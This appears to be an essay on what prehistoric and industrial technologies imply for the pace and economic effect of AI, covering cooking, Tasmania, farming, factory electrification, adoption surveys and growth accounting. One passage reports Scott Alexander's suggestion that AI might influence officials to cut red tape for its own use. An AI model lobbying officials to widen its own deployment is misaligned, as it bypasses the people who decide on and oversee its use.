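Fire may have had a larger effect than any later technology. In his 2009 book *Catching Fire*, the primatologist Richard Wrangham argued that cooking made us human. Cooked food is softer and yields more energy, so ancestors who cooked could manage with smaller teeth and shorter guts, and could feed a larger brain. Wrangham links the change to *Homo erectus*, which appeared nearly two million years ago with a larger brain and smaller teeth than its predecessors. He also points out that many women who eat only raw food stop menstruating. In a 2011 experiment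 by Wrangham, Rachel Carmody and Gil Weintraub, mice weighed more after eating cooked sweet potato or meat than after eating the same foods raw and pounded.

These findings show how cooking can benefit the body, but not when people began to cook. According to Key, convincing evidence of cooking goes back only about 780,000 years, a million years too late for Wrangham's argument. Wrangham's supporters reply that early fires seldom leave traces, but they then infer cooking from the teeth and guts that cooking is supposed to explain. *Burn Selection* (2026), for example, lists smaller jaws, larger brains and shorter guts as early evidence of cooking.

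Other changes in diet could have produced the same body. Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler argued in 1995 that better food, which need not have been cooked, allowed the gut to shrink and freed energy for the brain. In 2016 Katherine Zink and Daniel Lieberman measured how people chewed raw meat and roots. They calculated that an early human whose diet was one-third meat, and who sliced the meat and pounded the roots with stone tools, would have chewed 17 percent less often and 26 percent less forcefully. Stone tools are certainly old enough, so they explain the small teeth at least as well as cooking does. The two explanations are compatible, since cooking could have reinforced a change that slicing began.

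Tool use may also have shaped hands. Key reports that people with a stronger grip use stone flakes more efficiently, so natural selection could have favoured a stronger grip once a group depended on flakes. A *Homo erectus* hand bone from 1.42 million years ago has a projection that steadies the middle of the palm under heavy loads. Hand axes are older than this bone, but there are very few earlier hand bones to compare it with. Key says it is unclear which came first, as the projection may have made hand axes possible or long use of hand axes may have favoured the projection. Key also describes several other proposed links between tools and anatomy as conjecture for now.

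Early tools may have changed the hands and brains of the people who used them, and those people could then have made better tools. If so, the usual distinction between a technology and its users breaks down over long periods. Nothing similar happened with steam or electricity. Those technologies changed where people worked and what they could buy, but an economist can treat the people themselves as much the same before and after.

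Such a loop takes far longer than the period covered by any forecast about AI. A gene that gave a reproductive advantage of 1 percent per copy would need about 920 generations, or 23,000 years, to rise from 1 percent of the population's gene copies to 99 percent. Learning works much faster. Key cites a study by Erin Hecht and colleagues in which learning to make stone tools altered the connections between two regions of modern volunteers' brains. Someone who argues that AI will change human minds within a few decades therefore needs evidence about learning and habit, and *Homo erectus* provides little of it.

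### How techniques accumulate and are lost

People usually develop complicated techniques by adding to what others have taught them, which anthropologists call cumulative culture. *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission* describes it as a ratchet, in which each generation keeps earlier innovations and builds on them until the culture contains techniques that no individual could have invented alone. Key cites a study of stone tools in which Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault found that toolmakers relied on such techniques only from about 600,000 years ago. If that is right, earlier toolmakers may have used methods simple enough for individuals to reinvent, which would fit how little Oldowan tools changed over a long period.

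A ratchet can also slip. In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich published a model in which a group's skill depends on its size. Every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better, and a larger group produces more of these lucky exceptions. The change in average skill from one generation to the next is:

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

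Here N is the number of learners, α measures how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β measures how much the copies vary. If α is 8 and β is 1, a group of 4,000 gains 0.87 units of skill per generation, while a group of 1,000 loses 0.52. The break-even size is about 1,670 people. For an easier skill, with an α of 5, the break-even size is 83, so a shrinking group loses its hardest techniques first.

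Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there with one of the simplest sets of tools on record. Their ancestors had made bone tools and caught fish, but gave up both between roughly 4,000 and 3,000 years ago. Henrich attributes the loss to isolation, which left too few people who could learn from one another to sustain their more difficult techniques.

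The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the Tasmanians had tools adequate to their needs. In his comparisons of hunter-gatherers, the complexity of a group's tools was related to the risks of its environment and how often it moved, and had little to do with its size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues criticized the model more broadly in 2016. They argued that children in small societies learn mostly from parents and other relatives, and that the size of a group matters much less if nobody can seek out the best teacher in it. They added that most tests on hunter-gatherers find no link between population and complexity, and that estimates of prehistoric populations are too uncertain to test the model on older cases. However, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd had found in 2010, in a sample of only ten Pacific island societies, that those with more people had more kinds of fishing tools, and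 more complicated ones.

The Tasmanian evidence cannot settle the dispute. Thousands of years passed between the island's isolation and the losses, which may reflect a slow decline or a separate cause. Nobody has measured α or β for a Tasmanian skill, so the equation can fit almost any outcome. The model does show that a useful technique can disappear without anyone deciding to drop it. In the case of AI, this applies more to human skills than to software. A computer copies a program without error, so α is zero, and a program does not degrade when few people have it. But if most programmers or translators hand their work to AI, fewer people practise the skill and fewer beginners have an expert to learn from. Written instructions and recordings, which prehistoric Tasmanians lacked, would slow the loss.

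In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people need to understand a technology to improve it. They gave students a wheel with four spokes and a movable weight on each spoke, and asked them to make it roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel's speed depends on how far the weights are from the hub and how they shift its balance at the start. Each student had five attempts and passed the last two designs, with their speeds, to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels became faster along the chain. Yet when the experimenters showed students pairs of wheels and asked which would roll faster, the last students in the chains did no better than the first.

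In another version of the experiment, students also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this did not make the wheels faster. Most theories dealt with only one of the two factors, and students who inherited such a theory tended to neglect the other.

So progress in AI need not stop just because nobody fully understands how a large model works. But the experiment was very favourable to trial and error, because the students learned their exact speed after every attempt and lost nothing when a design was bad. A hospital or bank that adjusts an AI system may wait months to learn whether the change helped, and may harm people in the meantime.

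### Farming

Farming gives forecasters several independent cases, which stone tools and fire do not. People took it up separately in the Near East, China, Mexico and elsewhere, beginning more than 10,000 years ago, and they buried many of their dead. Signs of childhood hunger or illness in a skeleton include short stature, grooved tooth enamel and a pitted skull. *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture*, a 1984 volume edited by Mark Cohen and George Armelagos, compared foragers with later farmers in many regions and found that health had mostly declined. At Dickson Mounds in Illinois, skeletons from after the switch to intensive maize farming show more enamel defects, signs of anaemia and bone infections than earlier ones.

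Height alone can mislead, because farmers often moved into a region and brought different genes. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues therefore combined measurements of 167 ancient European skeletons with DNA from the same people. After allowing for genetic differences in height, they found that early farmers were about 3.8 centimetres shorter than the people before them, which suggests poorer food or more disease in childhood.

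In a 1992 paper on the "osteological paradox", James Wood and colleagues warned that skeletons can be misleading about a population's health. A child who dies quickly of an infection leaves a skeleton without lesions, whereas one who survives for years has time to develop them. More lesions may therefore mean that more sick people survived. This objection applies more to lesion counts than to the loss of height. Cemeteries also contain more children after the change to farming, but demographers interpret this mainly as a sign of more births, since a growing population has more children.

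Farming thus appears to have increased the population while making the average person worse off. Suppose a valley provides 100 foragers with ten baskets of food each. Farming increases the harvest from 1,000 baskets to 8,000, but over the centuries the population grows to 1,000, leaving each person with only eight baskets. The farmers cannot go back to foraging, because it would now give them one basket each. In 2011, Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor found a similar pattern across countries. Places where farming began earlier had denser populations in 1500 but no clear advantage in income per head.

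Schlott's claim that technology makes lives better was false of farming for thousands of years, although farming later made cities and science possible. Farming lowered welfare because births used up the extra food. This mechanism doesn't apply unchanged to AI, because birth rates in rich countries are now low and output has long grown faster than population. But total output can still rise without improving the average person's welfare, so a forecast that AI will raise output is not enough to conclude that welfare will rise too.

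### Technology in 1000 BC and incomes today

Diego Comin, William Easterly and Erick Gong asked in 2010 whether an early lead in technology lasts. They divided the world along modern borders and recorded whether each area had technologies such as writing, iron and wheeled vehicles in 1000 BC, AD 1 and 1500. They then gave each area a score between 0 and 1 for each date. They found that areas ahead at one date tended to be ahead at the next, and that the scores for 1500 correlated with income per head today.

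Comin, Easterly and Gong attribute 78 percent of the modern income gap between Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa to technological differences that already existed in 1500. Such studies use the logarithm of income, so a tenfold gap would be a factor of 6 associated with technology in 1500, multiplied by a factor of 1.7 associated with everything else. The link between technology in 1000 BC and modern incomes is much weaker and appears only in some versions of their analysis. They argue that early differences persist because people who already have many technologies find it cheaper to adopt the next one.

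Geography could produce the same pattern without any such advantage, because good soil or easy trade routes might have helped both the ancient economy and the modern one. Neighbouring countries also share much of their history, so a sample of a hundred countries contains far fewer than a hundred independent cases. Migration complicates the comparison too, since few of the ancestors of today's Australians lived in Australia in 1500. The link with modern incomes is stronger when researchers trace the ancestors of a country's people instead of using the history of its territory. Egypt and Iraq are conspicuous exceptions to the pattern, as they were among the leaders in 1000 BC and are now much poorer than Britain.

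Another problem with inferring from the ancient scores that early adopters of AI will stay rich is that the scores record only whether people had a technology, not how much they used it. An area where a few scribes could write gets the same score as one where many people could.

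## Estimating how long the effects of AI will take

People who forecast the speed of AI keep returning to the electrification of American factories, partly because statistics show how much electric power manufacturers used in each decade. The economist Paul David made this case famous. By the late 1980s, American companies had been buying computers for years with no visible gain in productivity, and David (1990) pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of the dynamo. In 1899, seventeen years after Thomas Edison began to sell electric power, 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity that drove factory machinery. Both shares took roughly another twenty years to reach half.

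### Electric motors in American factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineering journals of the time to reconstruct how this arrangement shaped the work. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and turning the shafts alone took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. If the engine broke down, every machine in the factory could stop.

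Electric motors entered factories in about 1883, and at first owners simply replaced the steam engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. The switch suited small workshops, because small steam engines burned several times as much coal as large ones for the same power. Large factories gained little unless they could bring in cheap power from a distant waterfall.

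In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted "group drive", dividing their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors for perhaps 40 workshops. An idle workshop could now switch off its motor, and a factory that made the change typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. But fuel was only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of production, so saving a quarter of it lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

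Putting a motor on every machine, known as "unit drive", did away with the shafts altogether. Manufacturers could then place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and put up lighter buildings. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported in 1901 that factories often produced 20 or 30 percent more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He relied on manufacturers' own estimates and had co-founded a company that made motors, so the figure is probably too high.

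Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* (1982), gives the horsepower of each type of engine and motor that drove factory machinery. The shares follow by division:

| Year | Steam engines | Electric motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 78% | 0.27% |
| 1899 | 81% | 4.8% |
| 1909 | 65% | 24.7% |
| 1919 | 39% | 53.1% |
| 1929 | 16% | 78.4% |
| 1939 | 8% | 86.1% |

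Water wheels, steam turbines and internal combustion engines make up the rest.

Part of the delay came from the supply of electricity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, report that power became much cheaper only after 1914 to 1917, when large regional power stations overtook the generators that factories ran for themselves. But they warn against blaming supply alone, because most manufacturers already had working plants built around shafts, and scrapping them didn't pay. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, also needed far more motor capacity. A motor that drives a group of machines can be sized for their average load, since they rarely all run at full power together, but a machine's own motor has to handle that machine's peak. According to Devine, the motors for unit drive often had a combined capacity five to seven times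 that of the single motor they replaced. Engineers were still defending group drive in 1926, and a few old factories kept a single motor and long shafts until the 1960s.

In the 1920s, an investment boom led firms to build new factories that they could design around unit drive. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which gave firms another reason to reorganise. After about three decades of growing by less than 1 percent a year, total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5 percent a year. Economists have since developed a general theory of such delays, called the productivity J-curve. David and Wright, however, think that electrification alone cannot explain the surge, which also depended on the labour market and the investment climate. Someone who expects AI to take as long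 as electricity is therefore also assuming that equally helpful conditions will arrive at about the same point.

The length of the delay also depends on when the count begins. Daly's wait of nearly a century starts with the first experiments with electric current. The wait from the first factory motor to the year when motors reached half of capacity was about 35 years. For AI, a 35-year wait would end around 1991 if counted from the first AI programs of the mid-1950s, in 2052 if counted from the transformer in 2017, and in 2057 if counted from ChatGPT in 2022. ChatGPT is probably the closest match to the first factory motor, because it was the first generative AI product that ordinary firms tried in large numbers, but someone who sees AI mainly as machine learning would start much earlier.

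### Adoption lags across countries

One technology in one country is a small sample. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. The average depends somewhat on the data and the method. A 2008 draft of the paper gave 47 years, and *How do new technologies diffuse*, a later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, gives 41 years for 31 technologies in 139 countries.

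The 45-year figure is an average adoption lag across rich and poor countries, meaning the time until people in a country first use a technology. It does not measure how long the technology then takes to spread there, so it is not an estimate of how long AI will take to have its effects. The lag may be close to zero in the country where an invention was made. For chatbots, it is already very short in most of the world, since anyone with a phone and an internet connection can try one.

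Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri separated the adoption lag from the intensity of use. When a technology's use is plotted over time, the curves for different countries have much the same shape, but a later arrival shifts the curve to the right and less use shifts it down. If telephone use in one country follows the same path as in another but starts thirty years later and is half as high after allowing for the late start, the extra lag is thirty years and the relative intensity is 50 percent. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2018) applied this method to 25 technologies in 139 countries and found that adoption lags had converged, as poor countries received new technologies sooner and sooner, while the intensity of use had diverged. In the later study for the World Intellectual Property Organization, developing economies used technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones.

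Countries catch up slowly in their use of a given technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito estimate in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that they converge at an average rate of 4 percent a year, which leaves half of a gap after 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. Intensity of use can still diverge if each new technology opens a wider gap than the last, even as laggards catch up in each one. The record thus gives little reason to expect AI to arrive late in poor countries, but some reason to expect people there to use it much less for a long time.

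### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same distinction between having a technology and using it to AI. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute they argue that its effects will take decades, because a new method has to pass through several stages before it changes an economy. Narayanan's slides illustrate the stages with software, and the essay supplies the limits:

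| Stage | Example | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models | Costly experiments, and researchers who crowd around popular ideas |
| Product | A code editor with AI | The work of making a capable model reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | The time people need to change their habits and learn the risks |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | The time that organisations and institutions need to change |

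Tests of a model's abilities therefore measure progress only at the first stage. According to the slides, they cannot show whether a product built on the model is useful.

Self-driving cars are the essay's main example of a slow second stage. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, became better than any human within hours because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improve by practice. Better software lets them drive in more realistic conditions, which yields better data for improving the software further. But a crash can kill someone, so developers could extend the trials only a little each time, and the process has taken more than two decades.

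For the later stages, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on their earlier research into about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Users have good reason to be cautious with more complicated methods. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption will stay slow wherever mistakes are serious, partly because regulators will insist on it.

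They hold that this would be true even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Suppose the four stages take two, three, five and twenty years, one after another, for a total of thirty. If invention became instantaneous, the process would still take twenty-eight years. But if AI also halved the time that organisations need to adapt, the total would fall to eighteen. So the disagreement about speed is mostly about whether AI can shorten the last two stages.

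### Objections to a slow forecast

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, the writer Scott Alexander argued that AI can spread quickly. The project is the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", a scenario of very fast progress in AI. Before a hospital can use a sepsis tool, its managers must approve it, pay for it, connect it to their computers and train the staff, but a doctor who wants a second opinion from a chatbot can just type in the case. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. He considers it almost trivial to fit AI into existing work, because people can consult it the way a lawyer consults a paralegal.

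Unlike a motor, a chatbot also needs no new wiring in the office, since it runs on computers and phones that people already own. That removes one of the two main causes of the delay with electricity, the slow arrival of cheap power, but not the other, the time owners took to rebuild their factories. Many factories of the early 1920s had electricity and plenty of motors but still ran groups of machines from shafts because their owners had not rebuilt them. Similarly, the doctors in Alexander's example have added a chatbot to a consultation that otherwise works as before. The 76 percent includes doctors who rarely use it.

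Alexander's second argument is that the most aggressive adopters set the pace, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative ones. How far this is right depends on the effect. National productivity is an average, so if firms that account for 5 percent of a country's output double what they produce per hour and everyone else stays the same, output rises by only 5 percent. For a larger effect, these firms must take customers from slower competitors or the competitors must copy them, and both take time. But an army or an AI company can cause large effects without waiting for anybody else. Alexander's group expects the most important adopters to be AI companies, governments and armed forces, so slow adoption by others affects its forecast less than it would affect a forecast of economic growth.

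He also thinks that AI could help remove the obstacles to its own use, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. Nielsen makes a similar point, as the first section described. So far the evidence comes mainly from programming. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, reports that AI has written about 90 percent of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and that some firms now write very little code by hand. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that turning a model into a product takes a lot of manual engineering. It is weaker evidence about the last stage, because software companies are unusually quick to change how they work, and a program that fails its tests can be fixed before anyone relies on it. Alexander concedes that industrial uses requiring robots or refitted factories face more barriers.

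*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be entirely right that AI will diffuse slowly, and that they are probably closer to right than wrong in doubting that the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. Its main objection is to their reference class, the set of past cases they forecast from. It argues that electricity helped people to act on their ideas, whereas AI imitates the thinking itself, so the two may not belong in the same class. If that is correct, the history of electricity is no longer a reason to expect decades of delay, but a forecaster who expects a short delay still needs other evidence for it.

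One way to estimate how long AI's effects will take is to compare how fast people have adopted generative AI with how fast they adopted earlier technologies. Within two years of the first mass-market product, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, whereas personal computers had reached only 20 percent after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor object that computers were expensive and that their owners may have used them for more hours. The 2026 essay instead compares AI with smartphones, search engines and social media, which took off within years, and adds that a survey of adults misses the AI that companies build into their own systems. Choosing a cheaper or more recent technology for the comparison therefore shortens the forecast, even without any evidence about how AI is used.

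### How many firms and workers use AI

Most estimates of how many American firms use AI come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the source of the 9 percent in the second section. On 17 November 2025, the bureau widened its question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function, including marketing or bookkeeping. Dror Poleg, a writer who charts the results, warns against reading the jump between the old and new series as growth in AI use.

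| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms, old question | Mid-2025 | About 9% |
| Firms, new question | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| Firms, new question, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Firms, new question | April to June 2026 | Just over 21% |
| People who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| Working hours with generative AI | August 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% |

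The figures of 18 and 32 percent come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026). The 32 percent figure, which weights firms by employment, is higher because large firms use AI more. If one firm with 1,000 employees uses AI and nine firms with 10 employees each do not, then 10 percent of firms use it, but they employ 92 percent of the workers. In Poleg's chart by firm size, which runs to 9 August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest use AI. The weighted figure overstates how many people work with AI because it counts everyone at a firm where anyone uses it.

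Allen (2026) takes the 41 percent figure in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* from a survey of individuals. Employees may use AI without telling their managers, so individuals can report more use than firms do. The estimate of working hours from the first section is two years old, but it is the only one in the table that measures intensity of use.

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Census Bureau, 2026) reports that between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of firms used AI and 20 to 23 percent expected to use it six months later. Firms' forecasts have become more accurate. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share of users to grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent. At the end of 2025, just over 20 percent expected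 to use AI within six months. The actual share in the second quarter of 2026 was just over 21 percent, according to TechInformed's summary of a study by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. A Federal Reserve note of April 2026 found a similar match between expected and actual use in the first half of 2025. Firms' plans are therefore a reasonable guide to the next six months, but most firms do not plan their use of AI ten years ahead.

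### A worked forecast with S-shaped curves

To look further ahead, forecasters often fit a curve. Few people use a technology at first, then many take it up in a short time, and finally only the reluctant are left, so the share of users traces an S. The simplest such curve is the logistic:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here s is the share of users at time t, m is the date at which the share reaches half, and k sets the speed of adoption. The odds, s/(1 − s), grow by a factor of e^k every year. They are 1 to 9 at 10 percent and 9 to 1 at 90 percent, an 81-fold increase, so going from 10 to 90 percent takes (ln 81)/k years, or about 4.39/k.

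Electric motors went from about 5 percent of factory power in 1899 to about 50 percent some 20 years later. The odds rose from 1/19 to 1, so the growth rate k is ln 19 / 20, or 0.147 a year, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent should take about 30 years. If firms' use of AI rises from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, roughly its recent pace on the new Census question, the odds go from 0.220 to 0.282, k is 0.376 a year, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent should take about 12 years. On this calculation, AI is spreading about two and a half times as fast as electric motors did.

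The first input is sound, as Devine's exact figures of 4.8 and 53.1 percent give 28 years instead of 30. But both answers are too low. Motors passed 10 percent in about 1903 and were still at 86 percent in 1939, so the rise took more than 35 years. The speed was never constant, as one can see by fitting a separate curve to each decade:

| Decade | Motors' share of factory power | Implied years from 10 to 90 percent |
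|---|---|---|
| 1889–1899 | 0.27% to 4.8% | 15 |
| 1899–1909 | 4.8% to 24.7% | 24 |
| 1909–1919 | 24.7% to 53.1% | 35 |
| 1919–1929 | 53.1% to 78.4% | 38 |

A forecaster who fitted a curve in 1899 would have predicted 90 percent by about 1917, when the actual figure was around 50 percent. This fits Comin and colleagues' finding that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when measured by how much people use them. If the spread of AI slows in the same way, a curve fitted now will be too optimistic, but one case cannot show that this will happen.

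The AI estimate is also very sensitive to its inputs. The Census estimates have sampling error, so Bonney and colleagues plot them with 95 percent confidence intervals. If the true shares were 19 and 21 percent instead of 18 and 22, the rise from 10 to 90 percent would take 23 years, and if they were 17 and 23 percent, it would take 8 years. Errors of one percentage point in the figures for motors would only put that estimate between 27 and 32 years, because the share rose by 45 points between the two dates. A rise of four points over eight months is too small to support a forecast of a decade or more.

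The estimate also depends on the dates used. It falls from 12 years to between 9 and 10 if we use the 18 percent for November to January and the 21 percent for the second quarter, whose midpoints are five months apart. Allen reports that adoption as measured by the old question grew by 68 percent in the year to September 2025, which implies at most eight and a half years. Comparing the 9 percent from mid-2025 with the 18 percent from the following winter would give less than three years, but mostly because the Census Bureau had changed the wording of its question.

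The two curves measure different things, so even perfect data would not make them comparable. The figures for motors measure capacity, so a factory with 1,000 horsepower of motors counts a hundred times as much as one with 10. In the Census figure, a firm that used AI once in two weeks counts the same as one that uses it for everything. The equivalent for electricity would be the share of factories with at least one electric motor, which could have been well above 5 percent in 1899.

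Capacity has its own bias, because unit drive needed more total horsepower for the same work. If one workshop has a 100-horsepower steam engine and an identical workshop has a 100-horsepower motor, motors make up half of the total capacity. If the second workshop then switches to unit drive and installs 500 horsepower of small motors, the motors' share rises to 83 percent, although they still drive only half of the machines. Some of the rise in the 1920s therefore reflects better use of electricity in factories that already had it. In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, the motor figures mix adoption with adaptation, while the Census figures for AI measure only adoption.

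The share of working hours in which people use AI is closer to what the figures for motors measure. By that measure, AI in August 2024 was still below the 4.8 percent that motors had reached in 1899. A second estimate made the same way would allow a better comparison of how fast AI and motors spread. But a curve fitted to such small shares could be as wrong as the one from 1899, whose date for motors reaching 90 percent would have been more than twenty years too early.

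## Estimating how much AI will raise output

How much AI will add to output is a separate question from when it will spread. Economic historians estimate the contribution of past technologies with growth accounting, which splits economic growth into the parts due to labour, capital, a given technology and everything else. Estimates for AI use much the same arithmetic, but with assumptions in place of historical records.

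### How growth accounting works

For output per hour of work, the basic formula is:

growth of output per hour = s × growth of capital per hour + growth of total factor productivity

Here s is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The formula assumes that owners of equipment earn about what it adds to output. If s is 0.4 and capital per hour grows by 2 percent, capital accounts for 0.8 percentage points of growth.

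Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, used an extended formula in 2000 to isolate the effect of computers and telecommunications equipment. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, applied the same approach to Britain. A technology's contribution now has two parts:

contribution = s_T × growth of its capital per worker + w_T × growth of productivity in supplying it

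The first weight, s_T, is the share of national income that this kind of equipment earns. The second, w_T, is the share of output that comes from the industry supplying it.

Between 1870 and 1910, income from stationary steam engines made up about 2.2 percent of British national income, and steam horsepower per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year. The first part of the engines' contribution is therefore 0.022 × 3.9, or about 0.09 percentage points a year. Crafts calculated the second part from the falling cost of steam power. In constant prices, using one horsepower for a year cost £7.9 in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910. With 9.66 million horsepower in place by 1910, the saving was nearly £38 million, or 1.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05 points a year. Steam engines therefore contributed 0.14 points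 a year, and railways added another 0.07.

### Steam, electricity and computers compared

The table gives contributions to the growth of labour productivity in percentage points a year. The figures for steam include railways.

| Technology | Period | From more equipment | From cheaper supply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
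| | 1830–1850 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1919–1929 | | | Roughly 1 |
| Computers and telecommunications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| | 1996–2001 | 1.02 | 0.77 | 1.79 |

The figure for electricity is much cruder than the others. It starts from David and Wright's finding that annual total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by more than four percentage points in the 1920s. Manufacturing made up about a quarter of the economy, so the increase added roughly one point a year to productivity growth overall. This estimate attributes the whole increase to electricity, which David and Wright do not, but it leaves out electric power in homes, shops and offices.

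Steam contributed almost nothing to economic growth during the decades that people associate with the Industrial Revolution. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power as water until about 1830, when engines made up about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital stock. Early engines ran at low pressure and burned a great deal of coal. High-pressure engines became profitable in textile mills only after a better boiler arrived in the 1840s. In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts (2004) estimates that steam's contribution to growth peaked about a hundred years after Watt's invention, and that railways supplied two-thirds of that peak contribution.

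Computers raised productivity growth far more than steam did. American labour productivity grew 2.43% a year between 1996 and 2001, and computers accounted for 1.79 percentage points of that. They added 0.68 points a year even in 1974–1990, when economists were complaining that computers did not show up in the statistics. That was nearly double steam's highest contribution. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, concludes that the contribution of computers was already relatively large before 1995, and that the real puzzle is why economists had expected more, sooner.

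Syverson's figure from the first section is that earlier technologies of this kind added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual growth for a decade or two. That fits computers and perhaps electricity, but steam never added as much as 0.4 points. A forecaster who considers all three cases needs a range that starts well below 1 point.

The table's figures don't measure how much growth each technology caused, for two reasons. Without steam, mill owners would have built more water wheels and the money spent on engines would have gone into something else, so growth would have fallen by less than steam's contribution. But the method credits a technology only with its own equipment and the cost of supplying it. Gains from rearranging a factory or moving it closer to its customers go into the remainder. Crafts thinks such gains from steam were negligible before 1850 but may have mattered a good deal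 afterwards. American statisticians also adjust computer prices for quality, which accounts for nearly 0.2 points of the lead over steam.

*Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2004) finds that technological change explains the whole acceleration of British labour productivity, even though steam contributed only a small share. In a 2021 article on AI, Crafts returned to this history and treated AI as a general-purpose technology that might also change how people make inventions. If it does, a comparison with the steam engine alone would miss much of its effect.

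In 1996–2001, computers and telecommunications equipment earned 6.3 percent of income in American business, and the amount of this equipment per hour of work grew by about 16 percent a year, which gives the 1.02 points in the table. By the same formula, if AI equipment earned 1 percent of income, the amount per hour of work would have to double every year to add one point, about as much as computers and telecommunications equipment did.

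### Acemoglu's estimate

Growth accounting requires data from the period it covers, so it can't be applied to a future decade. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu (2025), an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Nobel laureate, instead adds up the savings he expects on individual tasks. He relies on Hulten's theorem, under which a fall in a task's cost raises total factor productivity across the economy by the percentage saving times the task's share of GDP. If a task makes up 2 percent of GDP and its cost falls by a quarter, total factor productivity rises by 0.5 percent.

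| Step | Input | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks, by value, that AI could do or help with | 19.9% | 19.9% of tasks |
| Share of those tasks worth automating within ten years | 23% | 4.6% of tasks |
| Average saving in labour costs on each task | 27% | |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | 53.5% | 14.4% off the total cost |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 4.6% × 14.4% | 0.66% |

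That is less than 0.07 percentage points a year, about a sixth of what steam contributed at its peak. An April 2024 draft gave 0.71 percent in its abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduces in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). A labour share of about 57 percent would produce that figure with the other inputs unchanged.

Acemoglu thinks even this estimate is too high. The experiments behind the 27 percent figure tested AI on tasks such as routine writing and customer support, where it is easy to learn what a good answer looks like. Many of the remaining tasks, such as diagnosing an unusual illness, depend on context and have no clear measure of success. When he accounts for these tasks, his estimate falls to a little over half a percent.

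Since the formula is a product, doubling any input doubles the result. What matters is how far each input could plausibly move:

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| Labour costs fall by 50% instead of 27% | 1.2% |
| 50% of exposed tasks are worth automating | 1.4% |
| 50% of all tasks are exposed | 1.7% |
| All exposed tasks are worth automating | 2.9% |
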